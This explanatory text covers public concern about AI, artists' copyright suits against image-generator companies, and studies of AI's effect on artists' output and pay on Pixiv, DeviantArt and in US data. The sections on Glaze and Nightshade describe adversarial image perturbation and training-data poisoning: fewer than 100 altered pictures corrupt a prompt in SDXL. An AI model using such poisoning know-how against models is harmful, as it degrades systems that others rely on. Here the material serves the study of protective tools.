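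Gallup's figure probably misses some concern about AI. A person who fears that AI will take their job might say "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre might say "the cost of living". An issue can also matter a great deal even if few people name it as the top problem. The environment, including pollution and climate change, also got only 1% in September, yet governments have passed many laws about it.

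Election results are even less informative, because a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons. Voters who care about AI also may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

### Reading the numbers

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Jan Leike's post got 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar warning, and Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg writes that "over 100 million accounts" showed that the public was ready to discuss extinction, but X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views. Fewer than one view in a hundred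 led to a like, and some people who saw the post must have thought it was nonsense.

Lichtenberg is more careful about why the post spread. People judge a claim partly by how often they hear it, so a post that gets early attention, perhaps by luck, can seem more credible and spread further. Economists call this an availability cascade. It can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so Coxon's 150 million views, compared with Sharma's 1 million, don't show that Coxon was more right. Coxon also posted after months of growing anger about data centres, when more people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies.

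The number of signatures on a letter also has to be compared with the number of people who could have signed it. The July letter had 1,324 signatures by early August. Google and Meta together employ well over 200,000 people, but most have nothing to do with advanced AI, so it is hard to say what share of the relevant staff signed. There is also no record of the people who refused to sign. Resignations are just as hard to count. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, while Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, says that many people leave the industry for Coxon's reasons without making the news. Both could be right, since Zarkesh is describing one company and Alberto the whole industry.

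Lasting change would show up in figures that hold steady when AI is out of the headlines. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a month, so 1% is ten people, and chance can move the result by more than half a percentage point. One month at 2% would mean little, but six months in a row would be hard to attribute to chance. Regular donations to groups campaigning about AI would be better evidence than a burst of internet searches, because people may search for Coxon's name out of curiosity.

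A good test for the companies would be whether one holds back a model while a rival releases a similar one. The July signatories will face a more personal test if their own employer starts training a system they think is unsafe, because they could refuse to work on it.

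## Artists' lawsuits and protective software

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They could show a court an existing product and the pictures used to train it, which people who fear AGI can rarely do. Their case still has no trial date, and many artists have turned to software meant to make their pictures useless for training.

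### What the artists say was illegal

The artists' first legal complaint is about copying. LAION's collection lists the web addresses of pictures, so a developer must download the pictures to train on them, and copying a picture normally requires the owner's permission. American developers reply that this is fair use. To decide whether it is, a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the developer took and the effect on the market for it. The last factor is hard to apply here, because Greg Rutkowski can lose a commission to a generated dragon that doesn't resemble any particular painting of his.

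The artists also argue that the finished model contains copies of their pictures. If it does, a company may infringe copyright every time it distributes the model, wherever the training happened.

Finally, a generated picture can itself infringe if it reproduces a substantial part of a protected work, but resembling an artist's style is generally not enough. Copyright protects a particular drawing but not the ideas and methods behind it, so anyone may use Hollie Mengert's colours or paint dragons with lighting like Rutkowski's. Without that rule, the first Impressionist could have stopped others from painting in the same style, and most illustrators would owe something to the artists they learned from. The law therefore offers artists little help against imitation of their personal styles, which is one of the things they resent most.

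| Question | Andersen v. Stability AI (US) | Getty Images v. Stability AI (England) |
|---|---|---|
| Was copying for training illegal? | Undecided | Undecided, because Getty dropped the claim |
| Does the model contain copies? | Undecided | No, according to the High Court |
| Do the generated pictures infringe copyright? | Undecided | Undecided, because Getty dropped the claim |
| Did the company misuse a name or trade mark? | Undecided | Yes, in a few cases |

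### Ten artists in California

Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023. The artists rewrote it, and seven others joined them, including Rutkowski. In August 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Orrick let the copyright claims proceed against four companies: Stability AI; Midjourney; Runway, which had helped to train Stable Diffusion; and DeviantArt, an art website that offered a generator based on Stable Diffusion. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case, so Orrick did not decide whether any of the companies had broken the law.

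The artists quoted a boast by Stability AI's then chief executive as evidence that the model contains their pictures. He had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Sandberg's point about the file's size rules that out, because at a ratio of 50,000 to one, a one-megabyte picture would shrink to 20 bytes, enough for about 20 letters of text.

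The model may still contain some pictures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in the training data and got near-copies of 109, or about 0.03%. DeviantArt cited this as evidence that the model couldn't reproduce the artists' work, and the artists disputed what the sample showed. Orrick left the question for later, but he ruled that storing a work as mathematics doesn't prevent it from counting as a copy. If the case depends on memorised pictures, illustrators whose work appeared online only once or twice will probably find it harder to prove their claims than the owners of famous images.

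Orrick also allowed a claim that Stability AI had encouraged its users to infringe. The company argued that people can use its model legally, for example to make pictures without naming any artist. The US Supreme Court had protected the makers of video recorders on similar grounds in 1984, but Orrick thought this case was different because the artists allege that Stable Diffusion was itself built from copyrighted works.

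Other claims failed. The artists accused the companies of illegally stripping signatures and captions from their pictures, but Orrick held that the law against this applies only to identical copies, while acknowledging that courts disagree on that point. A 3D artist also lost a similar claim against Meta, though the judge allowed a second attempt, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The claim that DeviantArt had broken its contract with its members failed because its terms did not require it to protect them from data collection by others.

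The artists' best chance of protecting a style comes from trade mark law. Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of about 4,700 artists to advertise the styles his product could produce. Five of the ten artists claim that this falsely implied their endorsement, and that Midjourney copies the distinctive look by which buyers recognise their work. According to a trade mark treatise that Midjourney cited, courts have almost always refused to protect an artist's style in this way. Judge Orrick agreed that nobody owns "gritty fantasy paintings", but he let the claim continue because Midjourney had used the artists' names along with their look. If the artists win, companies may have to stop using artists' names in advertising, but users could still type those names in prompts.

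The case has moved slowly, partly because the artists asked for more time. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reported that in February 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on whether either side should win without a trial from November 2026 to February 2027. In September he postponed it again, to 29 September 2027, and wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). By then the case will be more than four and a half years old. Midjourney released version 4 of its model shortly before the artists sued and has since reached version 8.

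At the same hearing, Orrick will consider whether the ten plaintiffs can represent other artists. The group they propose includes only American nationals and people who live in the United States, and the claims for damages over LAION's collections cover only registered works. Many illustrators never register their drawings, so they could receive no money even if the plaintiffs win on every claim.

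### Getty's narrower case in London

Getty Images, a photo library, sued Stability AI in Britain in 2023. It accused the company of taking 12 million images from its website without permission, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images over copyright*. Stability AI did not deny copying Getty's pictures. Its witnesses testified that the training had taken place entirely on servers abroad, where British copyright law did not apply. Getty suspected that staff in Britain had done some of the copying but couldn't prove it. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this partly to Stability AI's poor records and partly to Getty's failure to follow up new evidence properly.

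Getty dropped its claim about training at the end of the trial. It also dropped its claim about generated pictures after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy", because its developers had copied Getty's photographs to make it. British law forbids importing or distributing infringing copies, which can include something made abroad if making it in Britain would have been illegal. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a computer file could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy of the work. Getty had conceded that the model stored none of its photographs, so the claim failed.

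Smith's ruling conflicts less with Orrick's than it appears to. Orrick had to assume that Stable Diffusion contained the artists' pictures, while Getty had conceded to Smith that it didn't. If someone later proves in a British court that a model contains copies, Smith's ruling that a file can infringe would help them.

Getty had limited success with its trade mark claims. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put imitations of its watermarks on generated pictures, and Smith held that Stability AI, not the person typing the prompt, was responsible for them. However, she found only a few infringing examples and had no evidence of how common they were. Wiggin (2025), a law firm, quotes her describing these findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

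In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she also insisted that her order explain how Getty had abandoned its claims about training, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. Getty went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Smith's ruling on the model stands unless the judges there reverse it. The appeal can't settle every British question about AI and copyright, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* points out. Getty is pursuing its complaint about training in a separate American case.

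In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled against Robert Kneschke, a German photographer who had sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while compiling its collection. The court held that a copyright exception for scientific research allowed the download. LAION is a non-profit, so the ruling does not necessarily protect a company that trains a commercial generator.

British artists have achieved more by lobbying. The government had wanted to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the copyright owners opted out, and its consultation received more than 11,500 responses. In March 2026 it abandoned that plan because of strong opposition from the creative industries, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026). Artists still have no clear right to payment.

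### The studios and their characters

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios have a simpler argument about generated pictures than most illustrators do, because copyright protects well-known characters as well as individual images. A new picture of Darth Vader can infringe Disney's rights even if no artist ever drew him in that pose.

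The studios have also obtained evidence that would be very expensive for an illustrator to pursue. Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control, under an agreement described in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios should then be able to search the training data for their films instead of inferring from the generator's output that Midjourney used them.

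By early July 2026, Midjourney had also asked the court to make the studios disclose their own use of AI (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*). A magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. A studio that uses generators can still object when a generator copies its characters, but its complaint would look less like a defence of human artists.

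Midjourney is also trying to remove the claim that it encouraged users to infringe. It relies on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the decision doesn't protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 23 November the judge indicated he was inclined to let the studios pursue the claim. The outcome could affect the similar claim in Andersen's case.

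If the studios win, image generators could be blocked from drawing famous characters but still be allowed to imitate illustrators who don't own any. The studios can also settle on terms that suit only themselves. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let OpenAI's users generate pictures of more than 200 of its characters, and the artists who had drawn them for Disney had no right to refuse.

### How Glaze disguises a style

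Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 to protect artists from people like Ogbogu Kalu, who had trained a generator on Mengert's illustrations. Glaze slightly alters a picture so that a person still sees, for example, a charcoal portrait, but a model in training processes it as something closer to an abstract painting.

This is possible because a generator doesn't learn from a picture in the form people see. Software first converts the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and some changes that people barely notice alter those numbers a great deal. Glaze chooses a target style very different from the artist's own and makes a temporary version of the picture in that style. It then searches for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to those of the temporary version:

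choose *δ* to minimise ‖F(*x* + *δ*) − F(*t*)‖², while the visible change ≤ *p*

Here *x* is the artist's picture, *δ* is the change to its pixels, *t* is the version in the target style and F converts a picture into features. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of features. Raising the limit *p* gives Glaze more room to mislead the model but makes the changes easier to see. These changes show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so a cartoonist may have to accept more damage than an oil painter.

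A generator trained on pictures altered by Glaze should connect the artist's name with the wrong style. Shan and colleagues tested this with more than 1,100 artists, who judged how well Glaze had disrupted the imitations. It succeeded more than 92% of the time under normal conditions, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to get around it. Artists were sensible judges because they know what makes a copy convincing, but the developers ran these tests themselves, on the generators of the time.

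Glaze can't protect pictures that are already online without it. Kalu needed only 32 of Mengert's illustrations, so an artist with a long public career who starts using Glaze would still leave plenty of old work to train on. A beginner who has not yet posted anything has more to gain from it.

### How Nightshade spoils a concept

The same group released Nightshade in January 2024. Glaze protects the artist who uses it, whereas Nightshade is meant to harm models whose developers take pictures without permission. For instance, it changes a picture of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's, but the caption remains "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

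In the developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted a single prompt in SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion. So few can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures because only a small fraction of those pictures show any one thing. The damage also spread to related words, so an attack on "dog" affected "puppy" too. The researchers got these results by training an existing model further on a smaller collection. If a company trained its model on far more pictures of dogs, it would take many more altered ones to corrupt the prompt "dog".

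Nightshade can work only if many artists use it, because one altered picture makes no noticeable difference to a model. Each artist who uses it bears the whole burden of altering their own pictures but gets almost none of the benefit. Its developers said they wanted to make unlicensed training expensive enough for companies to consider paying for pictures. No major image company is known to have bought licences for that reason.

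People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in its first five days, and MIT Technology Review put Glaze's downloads at about 7.5 million by mid-2025. Those figures exceed the number of artists protecting their work, because one person may download several versions and never use any of them. Later research found limits to the protection both tools provide. They may still discourage a casual imitator who can easily pick another artist, but an artist who posts more work because of Glaze could end up more exposed than before.

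### Refusing, labelling and banning

The great majority of artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never used AI, and most artists can refuse to use it without a lawyer or special software. Refusing lets them act on their conscience immediately. But it does little to protect their income, because clients can use the generators themselves, and it doesn't remove any pictures from training collections.

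Artists who refuse to use AI can try to make that a selling point by labelling their work as human-made. Not By AI offers badges that people may display if they made at least 90% of their work without AI, but it doesn't require proof, so a dishonest seller can use the same badge. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe and others, attaches a signed record to a file, listing the camera or program that produced it and any edits. The record is harder to fake than a badge, but it often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to a website. An honest photographer whose picture has lost its record is no better off than Alex Marine was with his wren.

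American copyright law gives buyers a more practical reason to want human work. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney to make his prize-winning picture, but in 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. Allen sued the office the following year. In a separate case in 2025, a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A publisher that puts an entirely generated picture on a book cover may therefore be unable to stop competitors from using it. This matters much less to a company that needs a picture for a week of advertising.

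Bans do more for artists' incomes, at least where someone enforces them. Comic-Con bans generated pictures from its art show, though a convention's ban mostly protects wall space and the show's reputation. In 2023 Paizo, which publishes the role-playing game *Pathfinder*, banned generated pictures from its products, and a publisher's ban like this protects paid commissions.

Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Magic: The Gathering*, had trouble enforcing its own ban on generative AI. In December 2023 it told artists not to use the technology in finished *Magic* products. In January 2024 it posted an advertisement for the game and insisted that humans had made it. Fans pointed out odd details in the background, and within days the company admitted that an outside supplier's picture included generated parts. AI features had become part of ordinary editing software, and the people who approved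 the picture had not noticed the generated parts.

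## What markets and platforms show about artists' work

A court deciding whether AI training is fair use has to weigh its effect on the market for artists' work. Economists have started to measure that effect with records from the websites where artists post and sell. Unlike surveys of artists, these records include people who would never have filled in a questionnaire. But the data are mostly counts of pictures, and an artist can post fewer pictures without earning less.

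### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Visitors look at the pictures for free, and some artists use the site to attract subscribers and paid requests. On 3 October 2022, NovelAI, a paid writing tool, added an image generator that was unusually good at anime characters and cost as little as $10 a month. In November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were made with AI.

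In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied how the launch of NovelAI's image generator affected artists already on the site, almost none of whom took up AI. Uploads also rise and fall for other reasons, such as holidays and conventions, so they used comic artists as a comparison group, because they were similar but much less affected by the generator. A comic has to show the same character in panel after panel, and NovelAI might change the buttons on a shirt or the strap on a guitar each time. Only 4% of new comics that November were AI-generated.

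The calculation subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect of the launch = change in illustrators' uploads − change in comic artists' uploads

Suppose illustrators posted 15% less after NovelAI's launch and comic artists posted 5% less. The 5% would be attributed to whatever was affecting the whole site, and the remaining 10% or so to NovelAI. Kim and colleagues also compared each artist with their own earlier record, and allowed for each franchise's popularity each month so that a new *Naruto* series wouldn't distort the result. The two groups' uploads had moved together before the launch, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without NovelAI.

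The data covered 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists up to March 2023. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', give or take about 5 percentage points. For pictures made without AI, the fall was 11.3%. The average illustrator posted about one and a half pictures a month, so a 10% fall means roughly one fewer picture every six months.

Fewer than 0.5% of the established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images. Almost 90% of the AI images came from illustrators who joined after the launch, and newcomers who relied on AI posted about 15 pictures a month.

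The most prolific illustrators cut back most. Those in the top 1%, who had posted about 12 or more pictures a month, reduced their uploads by about 15%. The bottom half, who had posted one a month or fewer, increased theirs by 7%, perhaps because some were using AI for sketches or details without labelling the result. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier study of Pixiv, suggested that AI couldn't compete with the best human artists but that amateurs might suffer. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone who posts a lot isn't always good, and an amateur can lose viewers and keep posting.

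Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall in posting, 14.3%, among illustrators who linked to places where they sold their work, compared with 9.4% among the rest. But the 14.3% is relative to comic artists who sold their work, and those artists had started posting about 12% more than other comic artists. Compared with other illustrators, the posting of those who sold their work held up better, by about 6%. Artists who sold their work may have had some reason to post more that winter, one that only partly applied to illustrators. The result is consistent with illustrators losing business, but it doesn't show that those who sold their work cut back more than those who didn't.

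The study probably misses artists who stopped posting completely. The researchers followed each artist only from their first post in the data to their last, so an illustrator who quit in October 2022 is left out of the November figures instead of being counted as posting nothing. If NovelAI drove more illustrators than comic artists off the site, the true fall was larger than 10%.

### Lost viewers or direct competition

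Kim and colleagues propose two reasons for the fall. The first is that illustrations lost viewers. Pixiv records when visitors bookmark a picture, so the researchers could count each picture's new bookmarks by month. After the launch, new monthly bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. An artist who hopes to turn viewers into subscribers gets less from each picture when fewer people save it.

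The bookmark estimate depends almost entirely on pictures posted before the launch, because the researchers compared each picture's bookmarks before and after it. It shows that older illustrations began collecting new bookmarks more slowly. A large number of AI images could easily push an artist's old pictures down the search results while followers continued to see the artist's new ones. The estimate would also exaggerate the loss if some visitors switched from illustrations to comics, since each switch would lower the count for illustrations and raise the count for comics.

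The second proposed reason is direct competition. If competition matters, illustrators should cut back most where AI images are most common. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by franchise and calculated, for each one:

AI invasion = monthly AI illustrations after the launch ÷ monthly illustrations before it

The figure was high for the video game *Genshin Impact* and low for *Pokémon*. A franchise with a figure of 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks than one with no AI images, judging by the slope the researchers report. Uploads were only about 7% lower, and a slope at least that steep would appear by chance about one time in 13. The evidence is strong that AI images took viewers' attention in particular franchises, but much weaker that artists posted less because of it.

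Franchises also differ in ways unrelated to competition. For example, some companies enforce their copyrights strictly, and fans of a new video game may be keener on new technology than fans of an old comic. Still, this comparison helps to separate the effects of competition from those of anger. If illustrators stopped posting in protest against AI in general, those who draw *Genshin Impact* would have no obvious reason to stop more often than others.

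Some illustrators seem to have changed what they drew to avoid competing with AI images. The 15% whose usual tags were most popular with people posting AI images had used the tags with the most AI images about 20% of the time, and reduced this by about two percentage points. The illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI images began drawing for slightly more franchises. An artist who had drawn only *Pokémon* might add *Naruto*, so that AI images were less likely to flood everything they worked on.

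### DeviantArt's adopters and the artists who held back

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt, where artists show their work and sell downloads, characters and commissions, launched its own image generator, DreamUp. The company initially assumed that every artist on the site agreed to let AI developers train on their work. Artists were furious, and within days it reversed the policy. Its notice, *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022), told members that the site would now flag all their pictures as unavailable for training unless they chose otherwise.

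In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) followed about 7,000 artists whose work DeviantArt had picked for its daily showcase. About 11% posted at least one picture that they labelled as made with AI. Kim and colleagues found that far fewer illustrators on Pixiv had adopted AI, but they counted only people who used it for more than half their posts. Both studies rely on labels, and some artists hide their use of AI. Du and Xue found that when a digital art platform began to detect and label AI images automatically, creators learned to evade the system.

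Established artists published 55% to 60% more works a month after adopting AI, according to Lin's comparison with artists who made jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand and didn't use AI. The 55% estimate is uncertain and compatible with anything from 5% to 130%. Before adopting AI, the adopters also already published more than five works a month, compared with 1.4 for digital artists who never adopted it. Lin matched some adopters to craft artists by country, age and gender, but this doesn't account for the difference in earlier output. Some artists might have taken up AI and increased their output that year for the same reason, such as wanting to go full-time.

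New artists who used AI published far more. Those who joined in August 2023 averaged about 1,500 works a month in their first three months, although people downloaded each work less often than those of artists who had joined earlier. The number of new artists hardly changed. As on Pixiv, a few newcomers produced a very large share of the AI images.

The digital artists who did not adopt AI published 21% fewer works on DeviantArt than they would have had they followed the craft artists' trend. For a typical artist in the group, that is about one fewer picture every three months. The estimate has a wide range, from 6% to 34%, and a second statistical method gave a 12% fall that could be due to chance. Lin thinks the true fall was larger, because the data do not include artists who deleted their accounts before it was collected.

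Lin looked at 1,467 artists who also had professional Instagram accounts. The digital artists among them cut their DeviantArt posts by 24% and their Instagram posts by 6%, though the Instagram drop could easily be due to chance. Lin concludes that they made as much art as before but posted less of it on DeviantArt. That is the most likely explanation, but the Instagram figure is also compatible with a fall of as much as 18%, so some artists may have been making less too.

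The artists may have been protesting about DeviantArt's training policy, which would make consent the issue, or they may have lost hope of selling anything there, which would make money the issue. Lin thinks anger or fear of future competition is a likelier explanation than a loss of viewers, because views per picture didn't clearly fall. Prices didn't clearly fall either among the 252 artists who sold downloads. But craft artists' photographs had also been available for training by default, so comparing them with digital artists cancels out any anger the two groups shared. The 21% therefore measures only the additional reaction of people whose work a generator could imitate. Stable Diffusion and NovelAI had also come out in the previous three months, and ChatGPT followed within weeks, so the study can't show that DreamUp alone caused the fall.

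Two studies that Lin cites are better evidence that consent matters by itself. In the first, photographers reduced their new uploads by about 40% after a stock-image website released a set of pictures, including theirs, for AI research. Other photographers on the site faced the same competition from AI. In the second study, artists on the Chinese platform LOFTER posted 40% to 50% less after it introduced a generator, and didn't return to their old posting habits when it removed the generator.

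Buyers may behave differently from viewers. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a marketplace for images that began allowing AI images. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the total number of pictures for sale then rose sharply, while the number made by people fell sharply. Customers often chose the AI images. Someone buying a picture for a brochure usually doesn't care who made it, whereas many people on DeviantArt follow a particular artist.

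### Pay in American arts jobs

Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University and Gallup, used US government data on arts occupations from 2017 to 2024 to test whether generative AI had reduced artists' pay (*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, 2025; final journal version 2026). He reasoned that if it had, pay would have fallen most in the occupations most exposed to it. He found no clear sign of this. The estimated effects on earnings were close to zero and sometimes slightly positive.

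Makridis measured exposure with an index that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model could do or help with, and gives some of the scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.

| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers, disc jockeys | About 0.50 |
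| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

The index is a poor measure of the threat to illustrators. Their score rises if a language model can help them write to clients or draft a portfolio description, but they worry about programs that make pictures. Composers score highest, although the generators that prompted the artists' protests made no music. The index also makes no distinction between helping workers and replacing them. Makridis points out that it is not a rate of automation, so a high score could go with higher pay in one occupation and lower pay in another, and the two would cancel out.

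His method also compares arts occupations with each other, so if AI had reduced pay by 5% in all of them, it would show no effect. The pandemic closed theatres in 2020, so dancers and actors, who are among the least exposed to AI, were recovering just as generative AI arrived. Hollywood's actors were then on strike for nearly four months in 2023. The recovery would make more exposed occupations look worse by comparison, the strike would make them look better, and the two effects may not cancel out.

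Other results from the same study are less reassuring than the one on pay. Some estimates show weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023. In a census survey, artists in those occupations earned modestly more in 2023, though the gain shrank somewhat in 2024. Their hours began rising in 2022 and stayed higher. If their hours rose faster than their earnings, their hourly pay fell. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that AI may have led artists to try more ideas and revise more often before anyone paid them for it. However, ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November 2022, so a rise that began that year may have more to do with the recovery from the pandemic.

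Makridis calls the findings "somewhat positive" in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), but notes the large statistical uncertainty and that the data cover only the early days of generative AI. The data end in 2024, and image generators have improved a great deal since then. Newer wage figures are easy to misread. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00* lists $55,490 as the amount American fine artists and illustrators earned "on average" in 2025, but this is the median. Comparing it with the 2023 mean of $71,420 would suggest a 22% fall that may never have happened.

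### How a small average hides large losses

Even a perfect measure of exposure might miss serious harm, because an average can barely move while some people lose most of their living. Take the shares of Japanese creative workers who told the Freelance League that they had lost income to AI, as reported by The Decoder. Suppose that the 9.3% with smaller losses each lost 30% of their income, the 2.7% with the largest losses each lost 75%, and everyone else lost nothing. If they all started with the same income:

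fall in average income = (9.3% × 30%) + (2.7% × 75%) ≈ 4.8%

About one artist in eight has lost income, 40% on average, and some of them probably can no longer pay the rent. But average income across all artists has fallen by only about 5%, and the median change is zero.

The fall in average income also depends on how much the affected artists earned before. If the artists who lost income had earned twice as much as the others, the average would fall by 8.6%. If they had earned half as much, as beginners and part-timers might, it would fall by only 2.6%. Gains by other artists could also hide some of the losses. If another 9% of artists had gained 20%, the original fall of 4.8% would shrink to 3%.

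The national data could not reliably detect a 5% fall among illustrators. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, American employers had only 10,910 fine artists and illustrators on their payrolls. The estimate of their mean pay has a standard error of 7.1%. Treating two years' figures as separate samples, the smallest change that they would usually reveal is:

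smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √2 × 7.1% ≈ 28%

The bureau combines three years of responses in each estimate, which makes the figures steadier but means that a sudden fall would take years to show up fully. More importantly, the survey covers only employees, so it doesn't include a freelance illustrator who loses half their commissions.

The census survey that Makridis also used includes self-employed people. But it records only a person's main job, as the National Endowment for the Arts (2025) explains, and its results group fine artists with art directors and animators. If illustrators made up a fifth of that category and were the only ones losing money, a 5% fall in their income would lower the category's average by 1%. An illustrator who loses enough work to take a job in a shop might disappear from the category, which could raise the average. Woronkowicz, Noonan and Malone found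 the same weakness in another official survey, which leaves out people who combine art with other work.

Combining many occupations makes smaller effects detectable. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used the employers' survey for occupations of all kinds and found that pay was 4.9% lower in highly exposed occupations than in barely exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. That is almost exactly the size of the fall in the worked example, but detecting it required data from across the economy. They also found a larger effect on starting pay, of nearly 11%, in data on individual careers. Such an effect would be easy to miss in an occupation's average pay if most of its workers started years ago.

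### Where the findings disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different people and outcomes.

| Study | Whose work | What it measured | Data end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Established Pixiv illustrators | Uploads | March 2023 | −10% |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly pictures already on Pixiv | New bookmarks | March 2023 | −29% to −32% |
| Lin | Showcased digital artists not using AI | Uploads to DeviantArt | December 2023 | −21% |
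| Lin | The same artists | Favourites per picture | December 2023 | −6%, possibly chance |
| Makridis | Americans in more exposed arts jobs | Earnings | 2024 | Near zero |

The falls in uploads are compatible with Makridis's result on earnings. Only 2.3% of the Pixiv illustrators included links to something for sale with most of their pictures, so most had little art income to lose. Employed animators and art directors may never post on such sites. The number of pictures posted for free also tends to change sooner than salaries, which employers seldom cut. Makridis's result is also compatible with the accounts of artists who say they have lost work, since a large loss for one in eight of them would not show up in his data. His study is evidence against a collapse in pay across the arts by 2024, which some people had predicted.

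The two estimates of the fall in uploads are also compatible. Lin studied artists who were good enough for DeviantArt's showcase and had stayed active for years, and on Pixiv, too, the most prolific illustrators cut back by more than the average. A true fall of 10% or 15% would be within Lin's margin of error.

The findings of Makridis and those of Azar and colleagues come closer to contradicting each other, because both studies used the employers' survey and one found slightly higher pay while the other found lower pay. But Makridis's estimates for the arts are imprecise, and artists may differ from accountants and programmers.

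The findings on attention are harder to reconcile. Lin's main estimate suggests that favourites, which are much like bookmarks, probably did not fall as much as bookmarks did on Pixiv. Lin's second method did give a fall of 22%, which Lin attributes to a few extremely popular works. The results may differ because the two studies followed different pictures. Kim and colleagues mostly measured what happened to old pictures, while Lin compared pictures that artists posted before the launch with those they posted afterwards. Artists with thousands of followers could keep their audience for new work even as strangers stopped finding their old work. Kim and colleagues could check this with the Pixiv data they already have, by comparing the bookmarks that new illustrations and new comics received in their first month, before and after NovelAI's launch.
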